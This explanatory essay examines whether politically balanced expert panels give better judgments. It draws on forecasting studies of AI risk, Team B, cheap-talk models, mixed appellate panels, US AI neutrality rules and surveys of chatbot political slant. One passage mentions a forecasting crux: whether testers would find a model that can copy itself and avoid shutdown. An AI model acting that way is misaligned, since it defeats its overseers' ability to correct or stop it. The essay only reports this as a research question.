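In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested whether people who share a party only reinforce each other's mistakes, which would make every one-party panel less accurate as it talked. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to err in different directions. For example, Democrats tend to underestimate the number of unauthorized immigrants in the United States, while Republicans tend to overestimate it.

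*Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) describes the design. The experimenters divided participants into single-party groups, 16 for each party. In 12 of each party's groups, people made three rounds of estimates and saw information about other members' answers between rounds. In the other four, people answered three times without seeing anything from the others.

George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports that exchanging answers made one-party groups more accurate and brought the two parties closer together. There was good reason to expect the groups to become less accurate, because people with the strongest partisan bias may be the least willing to change their minds. If they hold firm while everyone else moves toward them, the group's average moves toward their error.

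This result is evidence against the idea that a one-party panel is bound to drift further from the truth. But the experiment didn't include mixed groups, so it doesn't show that a one-party panel does as well as a mixed one. Where Democrats still guessed too low and Republicans too high after talking, averaging the two would have removed more of the error. Becker also noted that the participants were motivated to be accurate, whereas members of a public commission may care more about what their party thinks of them.

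Whether discussion helps depends on where a group starts and how its members influence each other. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that predicting the effect of a centralized network, in which a few people influence everyone else, requires knowing how the initial estimates are spread. A dominant chair could therefore help one panel and mislead another, even if both had the same balance of views.

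A panel can keep some of the benefits of discussion without letting one person sway everyone. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people first answered questions alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. A 20-member panel could try this by splitting into four independent groups, each with a mix of parties, before meeting as a whole.

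### Two camps on AI risk

Experts on AI are deeply divided over whether it could destroy humanity. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about this and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The other two skeptics and all the concerned participants were experts on the subject.

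The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in 2024, reports the results. At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 percent among skeptics and 25 percent among concerned participants. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The debate had little to do with some of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the drop to the growing attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk.

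The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the result. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups started from different views of how the world works. Skeptics assumed that big changes usually come slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

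Much of the dispute between the skeptics and the concerned group was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent.

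The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. A balanced AI panel might therefore not settle this dispute by running more tests, although skeptics considered dangerous behavior in a real system the most persuasive kind of evidence.

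Researchers who work with opponents on a shared study seem to change their minds somewhat more often, at least by their own account. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no change, and the rest gave a more complicated answer. Those collaborators usually had an experiment to run together, which is impossible for questions about the year 2100.

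If members don't converge, the panel's answer depends heavily on how it combines their views. A simple average of the two final medians is about 10 percent. A common alternative for small probabilities is the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of the two odds multiplied together, which gives about 1.7 percent. A median is even less stable on an evenly divided panel, because it falls somewhere in the gap between the camps, and adding one member to either side can move it to the edge of that side's range. A law that requires balance without specifying how to combine views leaves this choice to the chair or the staff.

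Nobody yet knows which camp was more accurate. Most of the 2023 project's questions won't have answers until 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute has scored part of a larger tournament from 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological threats. By the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

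Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts an 8.6 percent chance.

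Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have fixed this, because both erred in the same direction. A mixed panel's forecast would have been better than the superforecasters' and worse than the experts'. For clean hydrogen, the superforecasters were closer. They predicted a 2024 price of $4.50 a kilogram and the experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50, so the average of $4.00 was further off than the superforecasters' forecast. Including both groups couldn't correct an error they shared, but it was still reasonable, since it would have been hard to know in advance which group to trust on which subject.

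The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than the median participant, scoring around the 3rd percentile. That gap gives some idea of how much accuracy a panel could lose by filling seats with people who have the right viewpoint but no relevant skill.

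The tournament does provide one argument for having both camps on an AI panel. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so an official couldn't use their record in this tournament to justify excluding either the worried or the skeptical.

### Team B

Governments have sometimes tried to correct a suspected bias by creating a second panel with the opposite leaning. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, believed that the official National Intelligence Estimates underestimated Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed that independent analysts make their own assessment. CIA director William Colby rejected the idea in 1975, doubting that an improvised group could do a more thorough job than the intelligence agencies.

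The next year was an election year, and President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described the experiment as a concession to those critics. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment. Three outside teams studied one subject each: Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The team on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz, both known for hawkish views on the Soviet Union.

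Team B's report, which the CIA released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), argued that the official estimates were wrong about Soviet intentions and understated the threat. It described the Soviet economy as "large and expanding" and predicted a rapid military buildup. But the economy was heading into years of stagnation, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

The scholar Raymond Garthoff later reviewed the declassified records and concluded that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*. He also concluded that on several important points the team had "corrected" official estimates that didn't need correcting. In a passage quoted in Powerbase's *Team B*, he argued that a panel with more ominous assumptions would naturally reach more ominous findings.

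Defenders put more weight on Team B's criticism of how the agencies worked. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and praised it for identifying bad habits, such as rivalry between agencies and looking at each Soviet weapons program in isolation. It argued that some of these habits still distort American assessments of hostile countries. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* gives the defenders some support, reporting that analysts constantly made judgments about Soviet intentions but "more often assumed" them than stated them openly.

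Both sides can be right, because an outsider may correctly notice that analysts haven't justified an assumption and then replace it with a worse one. Team B's value as a critic is therefore weak evidence of its value as a forecaster, and it would be a mistake to give the same people both jobs without checking their predictions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* examined the experiment's procedures but deliberately did not judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

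Team B resembles the balancing members at 60 and 70 more than the informed opponents at 8 and 10. The board had assumed which way the agencies were wrong before anyone had measured the error, although Team B's members were not ignorant. A team of hawks would have helped if the agencies had been far too relaxed, but it could only make the assessment worse on points where they were about right or already too alarmed. A second outside team that doubted the Soviet threat would have given some protection, because readers could have seen how much each team's conclusions depended on its starting assumptions.

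A government could easily repeat the experiment with AI. Officials who thought their testers were overstating or understating the dangers of a new model could appoint a panel with the opposite leaning to review the results. The panel might find real flaws in the tests. But to learn whether the panel or the testers were more accurate, the government would have to ask both for specific forecasts, such as how many serious incidents the model will cause in its first year, and compare them with what happened.

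### Questions without a true value

Team B mainly assessed Soviet objectives, and claims about those were unusually hard to check. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms-control official at the time, as saying that outside experts might usefully assess Soviet capabilities but could not give an independent account of Soviet objectives. Whether Soviet leaders wanted military superiority is still a matter of fact, but the evidence is indirect and slow to arrive.

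For questions of value, however, a panel's squared error is undefined. Suppose the panel on AI sorting of emergency patients has to decide how often the system may wrongly send a seriously ill patient to the back of the line in exchange for shorter waits. If three members answer 1, 2 and 9 in a thousand, the average is 4 and the median is 2, but there is no true value to measure either against.

The choice between averages and medians then becomes a question of fairness. An average gives the member who said 9 more influence than the others, because her answer is further from theirs. A median gives the decision to the person in the middle, whose answer would beat either alternative in a majority vote if the other members preferred whatever was closest to their own. If the panel's makeup determines its answer, the argument for including different viewpoints has to be about who deserves a say.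 Reserving a seat for someone with no technical knowledge is hard to defend when the panel is estimating an error rate, but easy when it is deciding what patients should have to put up with.

Most reports on AI will mix questions of fact and value, and readers can't tell from a split vote on whether to release a model which of the two the members disagree about. A panel can make this clear by having its experts publish their estimates before a separate vote on what to do, possibly by different members.

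Separating the questions can also show that a factual dispute matters less than it seems. Some of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project regarded even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as a high risk. One argued that governments should respond in exactly the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying, because both were far too high. If that skeptic sat on a panel with a worried expert, the two might never agree on the probability, but they could still agree on what to recommend.

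## How a balanced panel changes what experts say

A panel can only combine the answers its members choose to give, and members who care about the result may have a reason to give answers they don't believe. Even an expert who isn't corrupt may exaggerate because she thinks her colleagues are wrong and knows that officials will act on the panel's figure.

### Exaggerating to move the average

Suppose an expert sits on a five-member panel estimating the risk that a new AI model will cause a serious accident. She believes the risk is 30 percent, wants the panel's figure to match, and expects her four colleagues to each say 10 percent. If the panel publishes the average and she answers honestly, the figure will be 14 percent. If she says 100 percent, it will be 28 percent, which is much closer to her belief.

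To bring the average all the way to her own view, she would have to give this answer:

answer = her belief + number of colleagues × (her belief − colleagues' average)

That comes to 30 + 4 × 20 = 110 percent, so the most she can say is 100. If she had expected her colleagues to say 28 percent, she would only have needed to say 38. The temptation to exaggerate grows with the disagreement on a panel, and a balance requirement increases disagreement by design.

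Her colleagues can exaggerate too. If they want an average of 10 percent and expect her to say 100, their best answer is zero, and the average becomes 20 percent. That is a plausible result for a panel whose members believe 10 or 30, but anyone who reads the individual answers will think one expert is certain of an accident and the other four consider it impossible.

If the panel uses the median, she gains nothing by exaggerating. The middle answer is 10 percent whether she says 30 or 100, and she can raise it only by persuading two colleagues to answer above 10. The drawback is that her answer doesn't move the median even if she is the only member who has read the test results.

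### What a biased adviser can communicate

The expert on this panel disagrees with her colleagues about a fact. Economists have mostly studied a different problem, in which an adviser knows the facts but wants a different decision from the official she advises. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when such an adviser and the official correctly anticipate each other's behavior, she reports only which of several ranges the true value falls in, not the exact value.

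An example in *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) shows why. Converted into percentages, a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and an official wants to set a rule's strictness equal to the risk. An adviser knows the risk but wants the rule 2.5 points stricter. If the official believed exact figures, the adviser would add 2.5 to each. The official would expect this and subtract 2.5, so the adviser would add more, and exact figures would become worthless.

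Ranges are more credible. Suppose the adviser can say only that the risk is 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100 percent, and the official sets the rule at the middle of the range she names. If the true risk is 25, she wants a rule of 27.5. She names the correct range, which produces a rule of 20, because the next one up would produce 45, which is much too strict even for her.

The further apart their goals are, the fewer ranges she can credibly report. The last column gives the average squared distance between the rule and the true risk.

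| How much stricter the adviser wants the rule | Most she can credibly report | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact risk | 0 |
| 2.5 points | 0–10, 10–30, 30–60 or 60–100 | 83 |
| 11.1 points | 0–28 or 28–100 | 332 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing | 833 |

This hurts the adviser as well as the official. Because the official allows for the adviser's bias, her reports can make the rule less accurate but not stricter on average. *Information Acquisition* (Stephenson 2011), a law review article on how institutions affect what officials bother to find out, describes a scientist who favors regulation and reports to a conservative policymaker. The policymaker discounts her alarming reports and may ignore her moderate ones, even if they are right.

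If the same scientist reported that a product was safe, the policymaker would be more likely to believe her, because the finding goes against her known preferences. This is an advantage of having both sides on a panel. A warning about an AI model would probably persuade more skeptics if it came from an expert who usually opposes regulation.

### When two opponents reveal more than one

Krishna and Morgan then considered an official who hears two advisers, who both know the truth and speak in turn. If both want to push the decision in the same direction, the official does best to listen only to the less biased one. If they want to push in opposite directions, hearing both helps unless both are extremists. An extremist on the strict side would prefer the strictest possible rule to the correct one, whatever the true risk.

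Suppose the true risk is 40 percent. The first adviser wants a laxer rule than that risk warrants, and the second wants a rule suited to a risk of 50 percent. The official adopts the first adviser's risk figure unless the second adviser's is at least 20 points higher, in which case she adopts the second adviser's.

If the first adviser says 40, the second can accept it or propose 60. Both are 10 points from the 50 he wants, so he may as well accept. If the first adviser says 35, the second will propose 55, which is closer to 50. The first adviser then gets a stricter rule than if he had told the truth. So he tells the truth whenever the risk is below 80 percent. Above that, a correction of 20 points would go past 100, and the official learns only that the risk is high. Stephenson notes that in the paper's published 2001 version, the official can learn everything if the advisers have a full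 debate with rebuttals.

In the model, the advisers are honest only because the official hears them separately and can choose between their figures. A committee that must agree on one report removes that check, because its members can settle on a figure in private and the official sees only the compromise. The result also depends on both advisers knowing the true risk and on everyone knowing how biased each adviser is. On a real AI panel, a low figure might be a tactic or an honest opinion, and an official who always treated it as a tactic would punish honest members.

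In 1989, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modeled a legislature informed by two committee members with opposing biases. Under an "open rule", the legislature can make any decision, while under a "closed rule" it must choose between one member's proposal and the status quo. They predicted that the closed rule would produce better-informed decisions, but that the open rule would do more to stop the outcome from favoring one member.

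*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) tested this model in a laboratory. Biased members still gave the legislature useful information, but they gave less when their biases were more extreme. When the biases were milder, the legislature did better on balance under the open rule, which let it amend proposals, than under the closed rule. This suggests that Congress would learn more from a commission of opposing moderates than from one of extremists, and that it should keep the power to amend what the commission proposes. But in this experiment too, the legislature heard from each member, which Congress couldn't do if the commission sent only a joint text.

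### Do opponents look harder for evidence?

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give a different reason for using opponents, which is that they do more research. Suppose an agency asks one neutral investigator to look for evidence that an AI model is safe and evidence that it is dangerous. If she finds both, they may cancel out, and the agency will do what it would have done anyway. So if her reward depends on changing the decision, she has little reason to keep looking after finding evidence on one side. If the agency instead uses two advocates and rewards each when their side wins, each has a reason to look for evidence for their own side.

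Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision maker promise payments that depend on the outcome. This is an important assumption, because members of a government committee usually get the same pay, or none, whatever the committee decides. They may care about their side winning, but that can also lead them to hide inconvenient evidence or distort what they have. Committee members also reach the verdict themselves, unlike courtroom advocates, who argue before a judge.

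Advocates can also do less research than a neutral investigator. Stephenson imagines a legislature that will change its policy only if two separate findings support the same alternative. A neutral investigator might look into both. But if a different advocate is responsible for each finding, and the advocates favor different alternatives, neither will investigate. Each knows that one finding won't change the policy by itself and that the opponent has no reason to supply the other. The decision to release an AI model could easily be like this, if it depends both on what the model can do and on how well its safeguards work.

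A minority member may work harder even without a special reward. Stephenson gives an example with three judges who each value a correct decision at 100 points. Before looking into the case, Democrats think the lower court has a 75 percent chance of being right, and Republicans think the chance is 25 percent. Any judge can find the correct answer and prove it to the others, but the judge who does this work loses 40 points.

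On a panel of three Democrats, each judge expects 75 points from upholding the lower court without research and 100 − 40 = 60 from doing the research, so nobody does it. If one judge is a Republican, he expects only 25 points from the majority's decision and 60 from doing the research, so he does it and the panel gets the right answer. In this example, the mixed panel is more accurate because its minority member is unhappy with the likely result.

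This works only if evidence can bring the two sides closer to agreement. If the minority judge expects the majority to reject his evidence, or to move further from his view because of it, he has less reason to look for any. The skeptics and worried experts who spent eight weeks debating AI risk barely changed their estimates, so members of an AI panel might reasonably expect the same. Whoever chooses members for balance should therefore prefer opponents who can say what evidence would change their minds.

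Requiring a consensus can either increase or reduce the research that panel members do. Stephenson explains that members who favor a change must gather enough evidence to convince the most reluctant person whose vote they need, so they may do more research and share more of what they find. But each member is less likely to cast the deciding vote, which gives them less reason to do private research. A consensus rule works better for a panel whose members can all examine the same test results than for one whose members each rely on their own expertise.

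### Mixed panels of judges

US appeals courts offer a better test of these theories than science advisory boards do. The courts assign judges to three-member panels at random, so some panels are politically mixed by chance. Nobody assigns advisory board members at random, so if a mixed board votes differently from a one-sided one, the cause may be who agreed to serve.

*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 votes, on subjects such as affirmative action, environmental rules and campaign finance. It classified judges by the party of the president who appointed them. Panels of three Democratic appointees reached a liberal result 61 percent of the time. The figure was 50 percent with one Republican appointee, 39 percent with two and 34 percent with three.

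Individual judges voted differently depending on their colleagues. The table shows how often they voted for the liberal side on subjects where the two parties' appointees tend to differ.

| The other two judges | Democratic appointee | Republican appointee |
|---|---|---|
| Two Democratic appointees | 63% | 44% |
| One from each party | 51% | 35% |
| Two Republican appointees | 45% | 30% |

A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted much like a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic ones. Across all the subjects, the party of a judge's colleagues made about as much difference as the judge's own party.

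A single judge from the other party can also influence a majority that could outvote her. When companies challenged federal environmental rules, panels of three Republican appointees ruled against the companies 27 percent of the time, while panels of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee did so 55 percent of the time. Both numbers are rough because the study included only 142 of these cases, but most of the other subjects it covered showed smaller shifts in the same direction.

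Judges moderated each other only on some subjects. In abortion and death penalty cases, Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently, but their colleagues had almost no effect on their votes. In criminal appeals, disputes over government taking of property, and challenges to the limits of Congress's power, even the judges' own party made little difference. Balance may therefore have little effect when panel members have firm moral convictions or already agree.

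One explanation, from Cross and Tiller's *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), is that the minority judge acts as a potential whistleblower. If the majority ignores settled law to get the result it wants, she can expose this in a dissent, and a higher court may reverse the decision. The majority can avoid that by following the law.

One study tested how political balance affects judges, using about 170 decisions from 1991 to 1995 by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases about federal agencies. All of the decisions cited the *Chevron* rule, since overturned, which told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges were 31 percent more likely to defer when the agency's policy suited the panel majority's politics. Panels with all three judges from one party were 17 percent less likely to defer than mixed panels.

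The 17 percent figure is weak evidence for whistleblowing. A difference that large would appear by chance about 9 percent of the time if mixing had no effect. Cross and Tiller also point out that the figure doesn't show why mixed panels deferred more. The majority might have given way to a minority judge for other reasons, even when it liked the agency's policy.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest several other explanations. A judge may find her colleagues' arguments convincing, decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble, or trade her vote for a more moderate opinion. Like-minded judges may also push each other toward extremes. Voting records don't show whether a judge was persuaded or just kept quiet. This matters for an AI advisory panel because a unanimous report is informative if the evidence convinced the minority members to sign, but misleading if they signed to avoid a fight.

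Judges who must vote for one side or the other tend to move toward their colleagues, while the expert whose panel averaged its estimates had a reason to move away from her colleagues. This is probably because the panels make decisions differently. A judge can only vote to uphold or reverse, and dissenting takes work, whereas an expert who believes the answer is 30 percent can easily report 100. An AI panel that averaged numerical estimates and then negotiated a joint recommendation could encourage both exaggeration and conformity.

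Courts also have advantages that most panels lack. A judge in the minority can appeal to established law, and a higher court can check whether she is right. Members of an AI panel have far fewer agreed standards, and often nobody above them knows enough to review their work.

### Who gets a seat

Exaggeration can begin before a panel meets, when a party leader appoints an honest extremist, and no rule about members' honesty will prevent it. Suppose the leader agrees with an expert who puts the risk of an accident at 30 percent, and expects the other four members to say 10. If he appoints her and she answers honestly, the average will be 14 percent. If he appoints someone who sincerely believes that an accident is certain, the average will be 28 percent, close to the leader's own estimate.

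This kind of selection excludes moderates. An expert who agrees with one party on licensing AI models and with the other on liability for accidents is a risk for both, because neither leader can predict her vote. Under a split appointment rule, each leader has only a few seats and will want to fill them with reliable people. Using the median of the panel's estimates would weaken the preference for extremists, since someone who estimated 100 percent would affect the result no more than someone who estimated 30. But leaders would still want people whose side they could predict.

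Experts who belong to no party are hard to appoint for a similar reason. Presidents have rarely appointed independents to regulatory commissions, even though party caps allow it. Many specialists in testing AI models have never donated to a campaign or spoken publicly about a bill, so party leaders have no record to judge them by.

A balance requirement is meant to represent the opinions experts already hold, but it could also give them a reason to adopt more partisan ones. Someone who wants a seat might build a partisan record by giving money to a party's candidates, testifying for its bills or stating her opinions more strongly in public. She may then feel bound by what she said to get the seat, even if new evidence changes her mind.

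### Getting sincere answers

The simplest remedy is to collect members' estimates in secret before any discussion. Krishna and Morgan describe earlier work in which experts care mainly about looking correct. When such experts speak in turn, later ones may ignore what they know and repeat what earlier ones said. Secret estimates prevent this copying but not exaggeration, because the expert at 30 percent can still overstate her view if she can guess what her colleagues will say. Secrecy therefore works best when the panel uses the median of its members' estimates.

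Keeping estimates secret throughout would prevent opponents from correcting each other, because the second adviser must hear the first to do so. A panel can get some of the benefits of both secrecy and debate by collecting secret estimates, debating them, and then asking for revised ones. Publishing both sets without names would show how much the debate changed people's estimates, though on a small panel with known factions, readers could often guess who gave which estimate.

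Published reasons make exaggeration harder because an expert who says 100 percent has to defend it. They can also let an official check the evidence rather than rely on the adviser's word, as the official must in the problem Crawford and Sobel studied. But Stephenson shows that full disclosure can discourage research. In his example, an agency that sets a rule alone gains 25 points from learning the true risk. If a legislature that wants a laxer rule can see the agency's evidence and change the rule, the agency gains only 16, because the legislature uses the information for its own ends. A minority expert who expects the majority to use her findings against her may also put less effort into research.

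The right to publish a signed dissent gives a panel member a reason to keep looking for evidence, since her evidence can reach the public or Congress even if she loses the vote. Cross and Tiller argue that the threat of a dissent can also restrain a careless majority. But members may write dissents to please the party that appointed them. Readers can partly allow for this by paying most attention to dissents that go against the writer's usual side. Appeals courts seem to do the same. According to *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, a judge who dissents against her own preference raises the odds that the full court will review the case.

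Scoring members' forecasts rewards honesty directly. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An expert who believes the risk of an accident is 30 percent expects a score of 0.21 if she forecasts 30 percent and 0.70 if she forecasts 100 percent. Scoring works only if she cares more about her score than about the panel's decision, and only for factual questions whose answers will be known within a few years.

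Long terms that members can't renew would reduce the pressure to please whoever appointed them, since members wouldn't need to seek reappointment. If Stephenson's scientist fears losing her post for seeming too left-wing, she may report that nearly every hazard is minimal, which makes her reports useless. A single long term doesn't protect her if the president can fire her at any time, and she may still want a later job with an agency or an AI company. Job security also does little about pressure from colleagues. Federal appeals judges serve for life, and their votes still changed depending on which two judges heard the case with them.

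## Balance among the people who test and rate AI models

The people who rate an AI model's answers are usually anonymous and the public sees only a score, whereas a judge signs her opinion, so readers can look up who appointed her. The US government now requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral, but its main guidance has no rule about the politics of the people who check them for neutrality.

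### What the federal rules require

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from deliberately building partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

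In December 2025, the White House budget office sent agencies memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which explains how to apply the order. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guides for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask how the vendor tests for bias, what the results were and whether it uses red teams to look for biased answers. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

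In practice, the company tests its own model and the agency reads the results. An agency could ask who the raters were and how they vote, but the memo doesn't require this. The memo also exempts the general testing standards that agencies develop for public use. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance in October 2026. According to Harper's (2026) *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, the guidance gives contracting staff templates for the documents they should demand from vendors and the terms they should put in contracts. As Harper describes them, these templates leave the choice of evaluators to vendors too.

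Evaluators' politics could matter a good deal under these rules, because the rules leave the hardest judgment, what counts as ideological dogma, to whoever applies them. The order forbids a model to manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Vought's memo repeats the principle without the DEI example. A Democratic and a Republican rater could both accept the principle and still disagree about which answers violate it.

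### The federal testing center

The government also tests models itself, through a small division of the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

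In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

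Critics fear the White House could soften or bury the center's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped such institutions would have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". A bipartisan selection process takes account of candidates' parties, which a nonpartisan one ignores.

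Neither would solve the problem the critics describe. Even if the center's staff were half Democrats and half Republicans, an official who disliked their findings could still refuse to publish them. Requiring every completed test to be published within a fixed time would protect the results better than a party quota, because outsiders could check them for errors whatever the testers' politics.

### Where politics enters a slant test

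To test a model for political slant, someone must first write the questions. The Washington Post asked several companies' models political questions and counted which side's arguments appeared in the answers (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Google's Gemini gave both sides' arguments more than 90 percent of the time.

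The result for ChatGPT depended heavily on the instructions given with the questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the Post's test. The Post's instructions limited answers to 30 words and asked for ninth-grade language, and the rerun got similar results when it used them. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent. Without any of the instructions, it fell to 34 percent.

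These figures measure different things. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side, so the Post's test mostly shows which side a model presents when it can fit only one. That is useful to know, but most people don't limit a chatbot to 30 words.

The rerun also dropped questions built around fringe positions. It kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This rule requires balance in the questions rather than among people, and anyone with polling data can check whether a question meets it.

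Chatbots partly fit their answers to the apparent politics of the questioner, so a team of progressives that writes prompts in its own words may get answers that conservatives would never see. A politically mixed team is therefore useful for writing prompts, even if a computer does all the scoring.

The wording of the raters' task determines how much their own politics affect the ratings. A rater asked whether an answer leans left must compare it with her own idea of the center. Counting the arguments for each side, as the Post did, leaves less room for opinion, but it gives weak arguments the same weight as strong ones.

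A Swedish project reduced the need for raters to decide where the political center lies. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts, covering 77 kinds of writing task and 107 political issues. They classified each text as for, against or neutral on a proposal, then compared the results with the positions Sweden's parties took in the 2026 election. Most models were near the middle, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed clearly from the others on migration, crime and gender.

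The parties' positions are public, so critics can check the comparison. But the middle of Swedish politics is neutral only in Sweden. American raters, for example, would probably place its position on health care well to the left.

The last step is to combine the ratings. With raters from two parties, the panel's average is:

panel's score = Democrats' share × Democrats' average + Republicans' share × Republicans' average

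Suppose raters use a scale from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and Democrats give an answer an average score of 0.2 while Republicans give it −1. A panel that is 80 percent Democratic scores it −0.04, which looks neutral. An evenly split panel scores it −0.4, and one that is 80 percent Republican scores it −0.76. The answer and each party's opinion of it are the same in all three cases, so readers can learn little from a published score unless they know the panel's makeup.

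### What raters from each party see

The largest study of this kind found less conflict between the parties than that example implies. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models from eight companies. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations. Raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Raters who knew that an answer came from Musk's company might have judged it by their opinion of him.

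*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a smaller one in models from seven. Raters judged OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's. They rated xAI's models the second most slanted, although the company advertised them as unbiased.

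When raters from both parties agree on the direction of a slant, changing the mix of raters can change its measured size but can't reverse it. The Democrats' ratings are also more persuasive, because the Democrats found fault with answers that favored their own side. A study with only Republican raters would have reached the same basic conclusion, but Democrats could easily have dismissed it.

The study measured perceived slant. In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and users saw the answer as left-leaning. That seems fair for a dispute about values, but when a question has a factual answer, users might see a correct response as slanted. Hall acknowledges this, and says some matters of fact or principle "may need to outweigh perceptions of slant."

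Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. Users found the resulting answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to trust them. A company could therefore aim to reduce perceived slant, although Hall thinks surveys on this scale are too expensive to run regularly. He also warns that cautious, two-sided answers may favor the status quo.

Other evidence comes from work on offensive language, where companies have long paid people to label examples for training models. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked people with different backgrounds and beliefs to rate social media posts. More conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. They were also more likely to call posts written in African American English toxic.

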